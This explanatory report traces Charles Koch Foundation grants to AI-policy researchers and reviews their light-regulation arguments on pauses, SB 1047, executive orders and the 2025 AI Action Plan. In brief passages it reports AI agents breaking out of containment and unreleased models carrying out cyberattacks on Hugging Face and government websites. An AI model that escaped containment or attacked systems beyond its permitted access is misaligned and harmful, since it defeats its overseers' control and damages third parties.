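# The Charles Koch Foundation and research on AI policy and innovation

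## What is the Charles Koch Foundation, and how does its money reach AI policy research?

The Charles Koch Foundation is a private foundation in Arlington, Virginia, that makes grants mainly to universities. Charles Koch, who ran the industrial company Koch Industries for decades, established it in 1980, according to *Charles Koch Foundation*, a profile that the grants-data company Grantable compiled from tax filings. The foundation held $758.9 million at the end of 2024 and paid out $64.1 million that year to colleges, research centers, job-training groups and a few policy organizations.

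The foundation's connection to artificial intelligence is indirect. Some of the research centers it supports, along with think tanks funded by other organizations linked to Charles Koch, have become prominent advocates of light-touch AI regulation, which means relying on existing law, courts and voluntary standards before adopting any new AI-specific rules. It is hard to establish how much foundation money funds that work because the grants, though public, often can't be traced all the way to the people who write about AI.

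### The foundation and its sister organizations

Charles Koch chairs the board, and his son Chase is vice chair. The other directors in 2024 were Charles's daughter Elizabeth Koch, Brian Hooks, Dale Gibbens, David Robertson and, from October, Derek Johnson. The Charles Koch Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2024 lists their names. This return, Form 990-PF, is the yearly public filing in which a US private foundation lists its grants. The directors are unpaid, and each works about an hour a week. A small salaried staff handles the grants.

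Journalists and critics often use the term "Koch network" for the separate nonprofits, advocacy groups and political committees that Charles Koch founded or that share directors and funding with those he founded. The Charles Koch Foundation describes itself as a member of the Stand Together philanthropic community, "a group of independent organizations with a shared vision". Two related organizations matter for AI policy. Stand Together Trust makes charitable grants to outside policy groups, and Americans for Prosperity is an advocacy organization that is allowed to lobby legislators and campaign in elections.

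Less familiar Koch organizations also make grants. Grantable lists a separate Charles Koch Charitable Fund, also in Arlington, which made a single grant of $63.0 million in 2024, almost as much as the foundation gave in total. Each of these organizations files its own return. A think tank could depend heavily on Koch money without ever receiving any from the foundation, so describing it only as "Koch-funded" doesn't specify which organization paid.

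Federal tax law holds private foundations to stricter rules than other charities because their money usually comes from one person or family. A private foundation may not lobby or take part in election campaigns, and it owes a penalty tax if it spends money on either. With narrow exceptions, it may not do business with its own insiders. It must also give away roughly 5 percent of its investment assets each year. For 2024, the Charles Koch Foundation's minimum was $35.0 million, and its qualifying spending was $67.8 million. A private foundation must also check how its grants are spent when the recipient is not a US public charity. In January 2024, the Charles Koch Foundation gave $49,043 to City, University of London, but did not receive the required report. It promised the tax authorities that it would withhold further grants until the report arrived.

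Despite the lobbying ban, a private foundation may pay for nonpartisan research on policy questions. It may also give unrestricted money to a public charity that does some lobbying, as long as the foundation does not earmark the grant for lobbying.

The foundation says it does not lobby, engage in advocacy or support political candidates. However, its tax return discloses that it shares directors with three organizations that can: Key Change, Movement Musick and Believe in People. All three are 501(c)(4) social welfare groups, which may lobby without limit and do some campaigning. Americans for Prosperity is not one of the three. The foundation's grants list includes no payments to any of them, so the documented link is through shared directors rather than money.

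### The Structure of Social Change

The Charles Koch Foundation gives most of its money to universities, which is not an obvious choice if Charles Koch's aim is to change policy. *The Structure of Social Change* (Fink, 2012), an essay first published in *Philanthropy Magazine* in 1996, provides the usual explanation. Richard Fink was president of the foundation when it was called the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation.

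Fink starts with a practical problem for grantmakers, which is that universities, think tanks and activist groups compete for the same money and criticize one another. Universities produce the big ideas, but results can take decades, and academics write mostly for one another. Think tanks work on live policy questions, but they publish more papers than anyone could read and too often measure success by press coverage. Activist groups produce results, but they lose sight of the larger picture and may compromise too readily. Fink grants that many of these complaints are valid and concludes that a donor needs all three.

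Fink argues for that conclusion by analogy with the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of production. Robinson Crusoe at first catches fish with his hands. Once he has saved enough food to take time off, he can make a net and catch more. Wealth grows as people invest in earlier and less direct stages of production. Fink applies this to ideas. University scholars supply the raw material, abstract theory that may look useless to a layperson. Think tanks turn it into solutions to particular problems. Activist groups then put those solutions into terms citizens can act on and build coalitions that press for their adoption.

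Fink himself worked at every stage. According to the biography printed with the essay, he and Charles Koch founded the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, in 1978. In 1984 he co-founded Citizens for a Sound Economy and its sister foundation, which later became the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. He also helped David Koch and Art Pope set up Americans for Prosperity.

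KochDocs, a website that archives the Koch network's papers and is critical of the network, treats the essay as the key to how Charles Koch finances policy ideas. It complains that Fink left out a further step, funding politicians who then champion those ideas. There are good reasons to read the essay this way, given who wrote it and what he helped build. But almost any grant fits the model, since money for the history of economics counts as raw material and money for a policy brief counts as a later stage. The essay is good evidence of how the foundation's leadership thought about giving in the 1990s, but much weaker evidence of the purpose of a particular grant thirty years later.

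Fink's essay does not mention AI. The foundation's current description of its giving lists "technology and innovation" as one of its fields but does not mention the Structure of Social Change model. The claim that today's AI policy grants follow that model is an inference by outsiders.

### The 2024 grants

The foundation's latest public return, dated November 2025, shows that it relied on its investments in calendar 2024. It received only $44,958 in new contributions, all from a trust in Charles Koch's name. Its assets still rose slightly because its portfolio gained $81.1 million on paper. KochDocs' *2018 Charles Koch Foundation IRS Form 990* (2020) shows that in 2018 Koch gave $50.0 million himself, two family trusts added $78.3 million, and the foundation's expenses were $147.2 million, more than twice the 2024 figure.

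The largest recipient was the George Mason University Foundation, a nonprofit that receives gifts for the university and its affiliated centers and passes them on. It got $23,675,637, or 37 percent of everything the Charles Koch Foundation paid out. Next was the Institute for Humane Studies, an Arlington nonprofit that received $6.09 million. The institute supports scholars and students interested in classical liberal ideas, partly through its own fellowships and grants, so it passes some of that money on to researchers. (It also ran the website that reposted Fink's essay.) Utah State University received $2.5 million, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a policy research center with roots at Utah State, received $500,000 separately.

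Much of the rest has no visible connection to technology policy. North Dakota State University and its foundation together received $3.0 million. Seven organizations that work on hiring, skills and job training received about $6.7 million, more than the Institute for Humane Studies did. They include Jobs for the Future and the foundation of SHRM, the human-resources association.

### Following the money to Mercatus

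The funding question matters most for AI at the Mercatus Center, because its scholars have done much to develop the case for light regulation. The center is legally separate from George Mason University. The foundation's 2024 list contains no grant to Mercatus.

The list does include the $23.7 million for the George Mason University Foundation, which is Mercatus's largest recorded funder. Civic Intelligence's *George Mason University Foundation Inc*, which reproduces the university foundation's return, shows $24,613,914 going to Mercatus for "program support" in the fiscal year from July 2023 to June 2024. Mercatus took in $39,338,379 in its fiscal year ending August 2024, according to ProPublica's *Mercatus Center Inc*. So roughly 63 percent of the center's revenue came through the university foundation, though the two fiscal years are offset by two months.

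The university foundation probably gave Mercatus about $105 million from 2021 to 2024, half the $210.9 million reported in Grantable's *Mercatus Center Inc*. Grantable's figure cannot be right, because Mercatus's entire revenue over those four fiscal years was about $186.9 million. Grantable lists the $24.6 million grant twice, but it appears only once in the return. That return is an amended one, so Grantable most likely counted both the original and the amended version. Its total consists of eight grants in four years, which suggests that it counted every grant twice.

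The Charles Koch Foundation gave the university foundation $23.7 million, and the university foundation gave Mercatus $24.6 million, but these figures don't show how much of the Koch money reached Mercatus. They cover different periods. The Charles Koch Foundation reports by calendar year, and only the first six months of 2024 fall inside the university foundation's fiscal year, so any part of the gift that arrived after June belongs to the next fiscal year. Mercatus also received about $0.9 million more than the whole Koch gift, so at least some of its money must have come from elsewhere.

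The university foundation had enough other money to fund the Mercatus grant. It received $82.9 million in contributions that fiscal year, according to ProPublica's *George Mason University Foundation Inc*. Excluding the entire Koch gift leaves $59.2 million, more than twice the Mercatus grant. Grantable's *George Mason University Foundation Inc* lists 124 funders. Koch money could also go to other parts of George Mason. The Charles Koch Foundation's *Major Grant Agreements*, a web page of its larger multi-year contracts with universities, includes a 2019 research grant to the Schar School of Policy and Government.

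Outsiders can't trace the money past this point because private foundations and public charities have different disclosure rules. A private foundation must publish both its large donors and its grants. A public charity such as the university foundation must publish its grants but may keep its donors' names private. Outsiders can therefore see money enter and leave the charity, but they can't match a particular gift to a particular grant.

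Some evidence points toward a pass-through. The university foundation has little discretion over most of what it receives. George Mason University Foundation's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Supplementary Information* reports that $91.4 million of its $92.7 million in cash contributions in the year to June 2025 was donor-restricted. If the previous year was similar, donors, not the university foundation's trustees, probably directed most of the $24.6 million to Mercatus. Mercatus also has close personal ties to the Charles Koch Foundation. Charles Koch sat on the Mercatus board until at least 2019. Fink was still a Mercatus director in the year to August 2024, as was Hooks, a Charles Koch Foundation director and former Mercatus chief operating officer.

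Figures from earlier years are of limited help. Kindora, another grants database, lists grants from the university foundation to Mercatus of $28.9 million and $28.8 million in the two preceding fiscal years, though it labels them a year late. Those sums were also around 60 percent of Mercatus's revenue, so the dependence is steady. The drop to $24.6 million was 14.4 percent. The Charles Koch Foundation's total giving fell by a similar 14.2 percent between 2023 and 2024, but this is probably a coincidence, because that total covers different months and includes dozens of unrelated grants. It would be more useful to look at the Charles Koch Foundation's gifts to the university foundation alone. If one of those had been only a few million dollars in a year when Mercatus still received $28.8 million, other donors would have provided most of that money, and the similar sums in 2024 would look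 like chance.

Even so, a good part of the foundation's George Mason money probably ends up at Mercatus. The amount is unknown, and these returns don't establish that Koch gave Mercatus $23.7 million. Mercatus also received $6.15 million in 2024 from Vanguard Charitable, which manages donor-advised funds. Holders of these accounts can recommend grants without being named in any public filing, so Koch money could reach Mercatus this way, as could anyone else's.

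### Why there is no AI total

Even tracing all of the foundation's money that reaches the Mercatus Center would not show how much goes to AI. Mercatus's tax return lists $17.2 million of spending under university research and teaching, a program for academic work on institutions in general. AI policy is one of many subjects there, as it is at Utah State and the Institute for Humane Studies. The foundation's 2024 grants to George Mason's foundation, the institute, Utah State and the Center for Growth and Opportunity total $32.8 million, about half of its giving that year. Most of that surely pays for other things. Nor is the total an upper limit on AI funding, since scholars at any of the dozens of other universities on the foundation's grant list might be working on AI.

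The stated purposes of the grants do not help show what the money paid for. The foundation described every grant in 2024 as "general operating support", including $1.1 million for New York University and $15,000 for Regent University. That term normally means money not tied to a named project, but it is hard to take at face value here. The foundation's instructions ask applicants for the specific project that needs support, and its guidelines generally rule out paying for university overhead.

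The published agreements are more informative, but they all date from before AI regulation became a major subject in Congress and the state legislatures. The foundation's page has 35, and only one is more recent than 2020, a 2022 agreement with Dartmouth College for a lab that studies political polarization.

Three of the agreements concern technology directly. In 2020 the foundation backed a new center at the University of Nebraska on the changing relationship between law and technology and its effects on society. Two 2019 agreements support a University of Florida initiative on the role and impact of digital markets and a New York University center that studies how information flows online. None of the summaries mentions AI, though the Nebraska center's subject is broad enough to include it. In 2024 New York University received $1,138,154, with a further $825,000 approved for later, the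 University of Florida's foundation received $414,137, and Nebraska received nothing. The return does not show whether the New York and Florida money went to these projects.

The table below lists the foundation's direct grants in 2024 to groups involved in the AI policy debate. "None listed" means only that the foundation made no direct grant to the group that year. Such a group may still have received money from Stand Together Trust or Americans for Prosperity, which report their spending separately.

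| Group | What it is | Direct grant from the Charles Koch Foundation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| George Mason University Foundation | Receives and passes on gifts for the university and affiliated centers | $23,675,637 |
| Mercatus Center | Market-oriented research center at George Mason | None listed; received $24.6 million from the university foundation, original donors not public |
| Institute for Humane Studies | Supports classical liberal scholars and students | $6,090,000 |
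| Utah State University | Public university | $2,500,000 |
| Center for Growth and Opportunity | Policy research center with roots at Utah State | $500,000 |
| Cato Institute | Libertarian think tank | None listed |
| R Street Institute | Free-market think tank | None listed |
| Abundance Institute | Technology policy nonprofit | None listed |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Right-leaning technology think tank | None listed |
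| Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) | Free-speech group | None listed |
| Reason Foundation | Libertarian think tank and magazine publisher | None listed |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Think tank critical of regulation | None listed |
| American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) | Association of state legislators and businesses that drafts model bills | None listed |

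## What have the recipients argued about AI?

Much of the recipients' writing on AI builds on permissionless innovation, a doctrine that Adam Thierer set out while he was a fellow at the Mercatus Center. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) starts from what he calls "the permission question", which is whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release something new. He thinks they usually shouldn't have to, and that anyone who wants restrictions should have to make a compelling case that the invention will cause serious harm. He thinks society can deal with other problems as they appear.

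The rival doctrine is the precautionary principle, which would hold back a new technology until its developers can prove it harmless. Thierer objects, drawing on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, that nobody knows in advance how an experiment will turn out, so a rule that allows only experiments proven safe allows hardly any. Such a rule can also make people less safe, because old hazards persist when nobody may try new ways of reducing them. The losses are easy to miss because they are things that never happened. By Thierer's account, the rules barred commercial use of the internet until 1989, and nobody at the time could see the businesses that the ban prevented.

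The revised 2016 edition of the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation* adds the story of Free World Dialup, an internet-calling start-up. Its American lawyers sought clearance from the Federal Communications Commission, which took 18 months to decide that telephone rules did not apply. Skype's foreign founders never asked for clearance, gained a two-year head start and won the market. The story comes from one of the start-up's lawyers. It illustrates the harm of delay well, but it is weak evidence about hazardous technology, since nobody feared that internet calling would cause a catastrophe.

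Thierer prefers remedying harms after they occur to imposing controls beforehand. He would start with education, social norms and voluntary standards, and leave most remaining abuses to the courts. He would also have every new technology law expire within two years unless legislators renewed it. In his chart of possible responses, which runs from outright bans to adaptation, he puts transparency on the permissive side and administrative mandates on the restrictive side. A law that requires AI companies to disclose their safety tests fits on both sides, and writers who share Thierer's general outlook have since disagreed about such laws.

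### Applying the doctrine to AI

Thierer applied the doctrine to AI years before ChatGPT. When the White House asked for advice on AI in 2016, Thierer and Castillo replied from Mercatus, urging patience. A year later, Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) argued against creating a federal AI agency in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*. Other scholars had proposed a robotics commission and an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for algorithms. The Mercatus authors objected that such bodies would subject innovators to official review because of hypothetical fears.

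That description doesn't fit every proposal they criticized. Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* proposed an agency to certify AI systems. Companies could still have sold uncertified systems, but they would have faced stricter liability if those systems caused harm. Much of Scherer's plan relied on the courts, as Thierer's approach does.

Thierer (2023), at the R Street Institute, extended the argument to far more capable systems in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He opposed a legal standard of "unlawfulness by default", under which developers would have to show that a system was harmless before releasing it. He argued that regulation had already stopped Americans from learning by experience in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. But he accepted that precaution may be necessary for some uses, such as pervasive automated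 policing with facial recognition.

### When a lawsuit comes too late

Critics of the doctrine argue that remedies after the fact can't work if the harm is irreversible or too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removes the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion in expected damage. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing advanced AI, argues more generally that markets handle risks to national security and social stability poorly.

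Dean Ball, a former Mercatus fellow and a prominent skeptic of AI regulation, accepts part of this. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he mocked the idea of suing Al-Qaeda in response to a pandemic started by terrorists. He thought AI companies might well have a duty to reduce such well-known dangers.

Thierer had anticipated the objection in the 2016 edition of his book, where he allows for precaution when harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and points out that governments already restrict uranium and bazookas. The worst AI scenarios meet only some of these tests. Human extinction would be tangible, catastrophic and irreversible, but people disagree about how likely it is and how soon it could happen. Thierer recommends cost-benefit analysis for hard cases, but here that analysis depends on a probability nobody knows. Ball puts the odds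 of an AI system turning on humanity by itself at "quite low" but not zero. Someone who thinks the odds are 5 percent could accept Thierer's method and still favor strict rules.

Thierer also responds that precautions carry their own risks. Sweeping controls could delay technologies that would prevent other disasters, or provoke conflict between countries. This is a serious objection to bans and global controls, but a much weaker one to a modest measure such as a duty to disclose test results, which causes little delay.

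### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Thierer responded within weeks in *On Pausing AI* (2023), on the Technology Liberation Front blog. He argued that civil rights law, consumer protection, product recalls, sector-specific rules and the courts already covered AI, and that officials could create new tools as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems" arose.

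The post made its opponents sound more extreme than they were. It said the letter called for a pause in AI "deployment and research", but the letter called only for a pause in training the most powerful systems. It also said that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was open to using nuclear weapons. In his *Time* essay, Yudkowsky endorsed airstrikes on rogue data centers and accepted some risk of nuclear war, but did not propose nuclear strikes.

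Thierer had a better argument about enforcement, which was that rival countries would not stop developing AI. In *Stop the AI Pause*, Orrell, Thierer and Meserole noted that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and rapidly expanded its program. Orrell worked at the American Enterprise Institute and Meserole at Brookings, so opposition to the pause was not confined to Koch grantees. But the treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, had no inspection system, so its failure is stronger evidence against unverified agreements than against agreements in general. Matthew Mittelsteadt, who later worked at Mercatus, had proposed ways to inspect military AI for compliance with arms-control rules in *AI Verification* (2021).

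In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not ask for a pause. In his R Street study the next month, Thierer complained that people used the word "existential" too loosely and inflated lesser threats. That criticism is fair to some writing about social media, but it does not apply to the statement, which was about extinction. Weiss-Blatt and an R Street co-author later developed the charge of exaggeration in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, an Abundance Institute paper, while granting that many AI problems are serious.

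The idea of a pause returned in 2026 in a more cautious form. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) quotes the AI company Anthropic as wanting the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The project, which is skeptical of such plans, answered that a global pause was still not viable. Employees of leading labs also published a letter that year, which TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* praised for separating preparing for a slowdown from demanding one immediately. Thierer's point about rivals doesn't rule out preparation, but it would apply again as soon as one country tried to slow or pause development.

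### Biden's order and open-weight models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report their training activities and safety-test results to the government. Thierer responded for R Street with *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* (2023). However, the reporting rule did not make developers wait for approval, and its defenders can reply that officials can't tell whether existing law is adequate without knowing what the models can do. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argued in 2026 that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient" after several AI agents broke out of containment. Arnold wanted mandatory incident reports and government power to investigate.

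The complaint about permission applies better to a later order, which President Trump signed in June 2026. It set up an officially voluntary testing program for frontier models, the most capable ones. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball called the program a de facto licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials running it. He pointed out that the administration had already withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model.

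Biden's order also led to an inquiry into open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, took public comments in early 2024. In July it concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions but recommended continued monitoring.

Ball argued against early restrictions in his 80,000 Hours interview, a year after the inquiry. He said regulation "invites path dependency", meaning that early rules are hard to undo. Open models might prove a useful check on the power of a few AI companies, and a hasty law could remove that check. The usual reply is that releasing a model is hard to undo too, because the developer can't recall the copies people already have or repair their safeguards. Both sides are worried about an irreversible mistake, so Thierer's criteria don't settle the matter.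 Ball has become more hesitant. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 podcast episode, he was still a "spiritual supporter of open source", but called the economic and national-security realities "pretty rough".

### SB 1047: regulating models or their uses

California's SB 1047 was the most direct test of the doctrine. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024 to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill placed duties on the models' developers and on the cloud companies that supplied the computing power to train them.

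Ball attacked the California bill almost immediately in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, writing that it would apply the precautionary principle to all AI development and effectively outlaw new open-source models. He was then at the Hoover Institution and moved to Mercatus later that year, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he was a board member. In an April 2024 email, published on Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, he argued that developers would have to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability, which nobody can do for a general-purpose tool.

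Ball was right that nobody can give such a guarantee, but he overstated what SB 1047 demanded. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance" from developers, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* explains. It also targeted the most powerful models rather than all AI development.

He made a more original argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, also in Hyperdimensional. He imagines a new state office that polices catastrophic risks from frontier AI models. If few such risks appear, its staff need something else to do. Meanwhile, parents start using the same models to teach their children at home, and the teachers' unions feel threatened. Legislators allied with the unions press the office to look into bias or curriculum standards. It reopens the developers' safety paperwork, demands internal records, and perhaps gets a larger budget as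 a reward. Over ten or twenty years, the office goes from preventing disasters to regulating everyday uses of AI.

Ball's argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require bad faith from anyone. Its weakness is that political pressure exists even without an AI office. One reader commented on the essay that, in that case, a scandal would push legislators to write a broader law in a panic, so a modest law now might prevent a worse one later. The final version of the bill dropped the separate office that Ball had used as his example.

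Ball proposed regulating what people do with AI instead of the models themselves. People outside the Koch network made similar arguments. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that developers and industry groups criticized it for regulating model development instead of harmful uses. ECIPE (2024), a study from a Brussels think tank, argued that existing law in California and the EU already covered most uses of AI. Ball thought the bill reached too far, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September partly because he thought it was too narrow. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) recounts his warning that the bill would miss smaller, specialized models that could be just as dangerous.

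Events in 2026 weakened the case for regulating only how AI is used. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) describe company experiments that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models had not been released, so there were no customers whose conduct a use-based law could regulate. Laws against computer intrusion may still apply to the developers, but only after an attack.

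In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) dispute the reliance on existing law more broadly. They argue that statutes written for other industries fit worse with each new technology, and they want Congress to create an expert agency. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2026) counters that risks in the industries that use AI matter as much as risks from frontier models, and that developers can't manage all these risks alone. That is a good reason to regulate uses, but it doesn't justify leaving development unregulated.

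### Europe as a warning

These writers often treat the European Union as an example of what to avoid. Thierer told a House subcommittee that American AI companies were caught between a "Brussels Effect" of overzealous European rules and a "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state and local ones. The obvious target is the EU's AI Act, which bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and adds duties for general-purpose models.

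A common version of the warning is that regulation made Europe fall behind in AI. If Europe was already behind when Thierer published *Why the Future of AI Will Not Be Invented in Europe* in August 2022, the AI Act can't have been the cause, because it came into force two years later. Older European laws, such as those on data protection, may have contributed, but so may a shortage of venture capital. The Act could still widen the gap.

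LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examined the Act's reporting duties after the Hugging Face attack and found important limitations. It warned that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the rules according to their purpose.

### Where the recipients differ

Ball and Thierer disagree most clearly about state transparency laws. Thierer sees state rules mainly as a burden on innovators. In the June 2026 podcast, Ball praised the states as laboratories and welcomed the similar transparency provisions in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He was much less happy with other state laws, such as the Illinois ban on AI therapy.

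In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Cato's Londono (2026) takes a position somewhere between theirs. He expected the new Congress to want heavy regulation and the president to veto it, and saw room for a light federal law that addressed "core concerns". The views of Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, have been closer to Thierer's. In 2022 the two co-wrote an essay warning of a "coming onslaught" of algorithmic-fairness rules.

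Ball has moved furthest on catastrophic risk. In 2024 he dismissed as science fiction the idea in SB 1047 that models might commit crimes on their own or "escape" from data centers. By 2025 he was calling for companies to guard against misuse, and had proposed tying catastrophic-risk rules to a company's research spending instead of to the computing power used for one model. In 2026 he turned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. He expected gradual progress but wanted to "measure twice and cut once". He was interested in having the Federal Trade Commission announce that labs could make a narrow agreement to slow down without being treated as a cartel. He also acknowledged that the most important decisions would increasingly come before release, when rules triggered by deployment would not yet apply.

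Stronger models may be only part of the explanation. Ball announced in that podcast that he was leaving the Foundation for American Innovation to build a policy team at OpenAI. He said he would keep an independent public voice, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in these rules. Some of his views have not changed, above all his opposition to government licensing.

State capacity, the government's ability to understand and supervise AI, is another source of disagreement. Ball fears that secret testing by intelligence agencies would leave decisions to a few officials who know little about the technology. He has welcomed independent verification organizations, private bodies that check AI systems against public safety goals. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a market-minded reply to Ball, Stout (2026) doubts that these organizations would reduce the state's role, because they would need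 licenses, access to company secrets and power to revoke certificates. The companies would also pay their own examiners, as banks paid the credit-rating agencies. Stout prefers rules against specific misuse, perhaps with identity checks for users of the most dangerous capabilities. Those checks could catch a customer planning an attack, but they would not have prevented the 2026 incidents inside the labs.

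### Jobs and growth

The Mercatus work on employment relies heavily on history. In a 2017 paper, Thierer and his co-authors recall a 1963 *Life* magazine cover that announced a "point of no return" for workers facing automation. That prediction proved wrong, like many earlier ones. They also cite a Deloitte survey of 200 years of technological change, which found that machines had destroyed some jobs but raised employment over time, and a 2015 analysis, which found that companies that used industrial robots extensively had added 1.25 million jobs in six years.

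The robot figure is weak evidence because growing companies tend to both buy more robots and hire more people. The figure also doesn't count jobs lost at competitors. The paper's growth forecasts also need care. The Mercatus Center authors report a prediction that revenue from AI in health care would rise from $633.8 million in 2014 to $6.6 trillion in 2021. They must have meant $6.6 billion, since $6.6 trillion was about a third of the US economy in 2017.

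The historical argument is stronger, but it assumes that people will keep finding work that machines can't do. Research on explosive growth gives reason to doubt that assumption. Thierer (2024), in testimony to Congress on AI and the economy, cited two studies of whether AI could cause such growth. Explosive growth is plausible largely because AI might replace human labor across most of the economy, and in that case the experience of 1963 is a poor guide. Ball told 80,000 Hours that he expects economic output to be much higher in 2040, but does not think human well-being will automatically follow. He offered the agricultural revolution as a possible precedent, while noting that historians dispute whether it left ordinary people worse off.

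## How have these ideas entered law and government?

Americans for Prosperity does the Koch network's most direct political work on AI. It has pressed the federal government and state legislatures to leave AI mostly unregulated. Scholars from the Mercatus Center, R Street and the Abundance Institute have worked on the same issues by testifying, advocating for bills and, in one case, serving as a White House adviser.

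### The AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan, and federal officials then asked the public for suggestions. In its March 14 response, Americans for Prosperity (2025) complained that the states had already produced more than 800 proposals to regulate AI that year, about 11 a day, and described such proposals as "couched in fear of the technology". It cited Colorado's AI Act and California's vetoed SB 1047 as examples to avoid, and praised the Clinton administration for leaving the early internet to the market.

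About four of the filing's ten pages concern electricity. The analysts cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centers' power demand would grow by 160 percent by 2030, and they wanted the government to remove permitting rules so that supply could keep up. Only one new nuclear reactor had gone from license to completion in almost half a century, and they blamed those rules. They also criticized the "precautionary principle", applying Thierer's argument about software to power plants and pipelines.

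The administration published its plan in July. The table compares the filing with the plan's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Subject | What Americans for Prosperity requested | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | A moratorium to create a "learning period" | No moratorium. Agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI money, but should not interfere with "prudent" state laws |
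| Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under relaxed rules | A federal program for AI, similar to one for financial services | Sandboxes or AI centers of excellence, with help from regulators |
| Open-source models | No legislation that would hinder them | Active encouragement, including better access to computing power for startups and academics |
| Federal land | Serious consideration of leasing it for data centers | Agencies to find suitable sites and make them available |
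| Energy and permits | Less red tape and more supply | Exemptions from environmental review for many data-center projects, and faster permits |

The overlap is large, but it is weak evidence that the filing changed anything. The federal coordination office NITRD posted 10,068 responses to the same request. Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Business Roundtable among the respondents, and the R Street Institute also filed comments. Stanford HAI (2025), writing with two other Stanford centers, put open innovation first among its recommendations. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, wanted the government to prioritize open models in its own work. Trump had also revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, so Americans for Prosperity was largely urging the White House to go further in a direction it had already chosen.

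The plan left out the moratorium, the filing's boldest request. It also gives the government several jobs that Americans for Prosperity never mentioned. It recommends more government testing of AI models and federal research into how they work internally, and it would limit federal contracts to developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias".

Americans for Prosperity welcomed the plan anyway. According to DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, the White House website carried the group's praise alongside statements from Chevron, Meta and Palantir.

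### Dean Ball's part in the plan

The evidence that Ball influenced the plan is much stronger. Before entering government, he was both a research fellow at Mercatus and a nonresident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dean Ball*. He joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025, a month after the comment period closed, and left on August 11, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. The think tank's own announcement, Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025), credits him with "a key role" in the drafting.

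Ball discussed the job that month on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). He said officials had told him from the start that much of it would be leading the drafting of the plan. He also said that White House staff sometimes had 20 minutes to settle a complicated question and so needed well-developed ideas before they arrived, which suggests that his earlier work mattered. But he insisted that a staff member has to carry out the president's vision even where the two disagree, and he described the drafting as a search for something that rival factions on the right could accept. His account indicates that he was an important author of the plan, but it does not show which provisions were his.

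The funding link is less direct. Although the Koch share of Mercatus's funding is unknown, DeSmog names Stand Together Trust as a supporter of the Foundation for American Innovation, so Koch organizations helped support at least one institution that employed Ball. This support doesn't show that any of them arranged his White House job or told him what to write.

The appointment also did not secure a lasting ally in government. In July 2026, when Ball was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that a senior administration official and a key adviser were attacking his views on regulation.

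### Preemption and the 2025 moratorium

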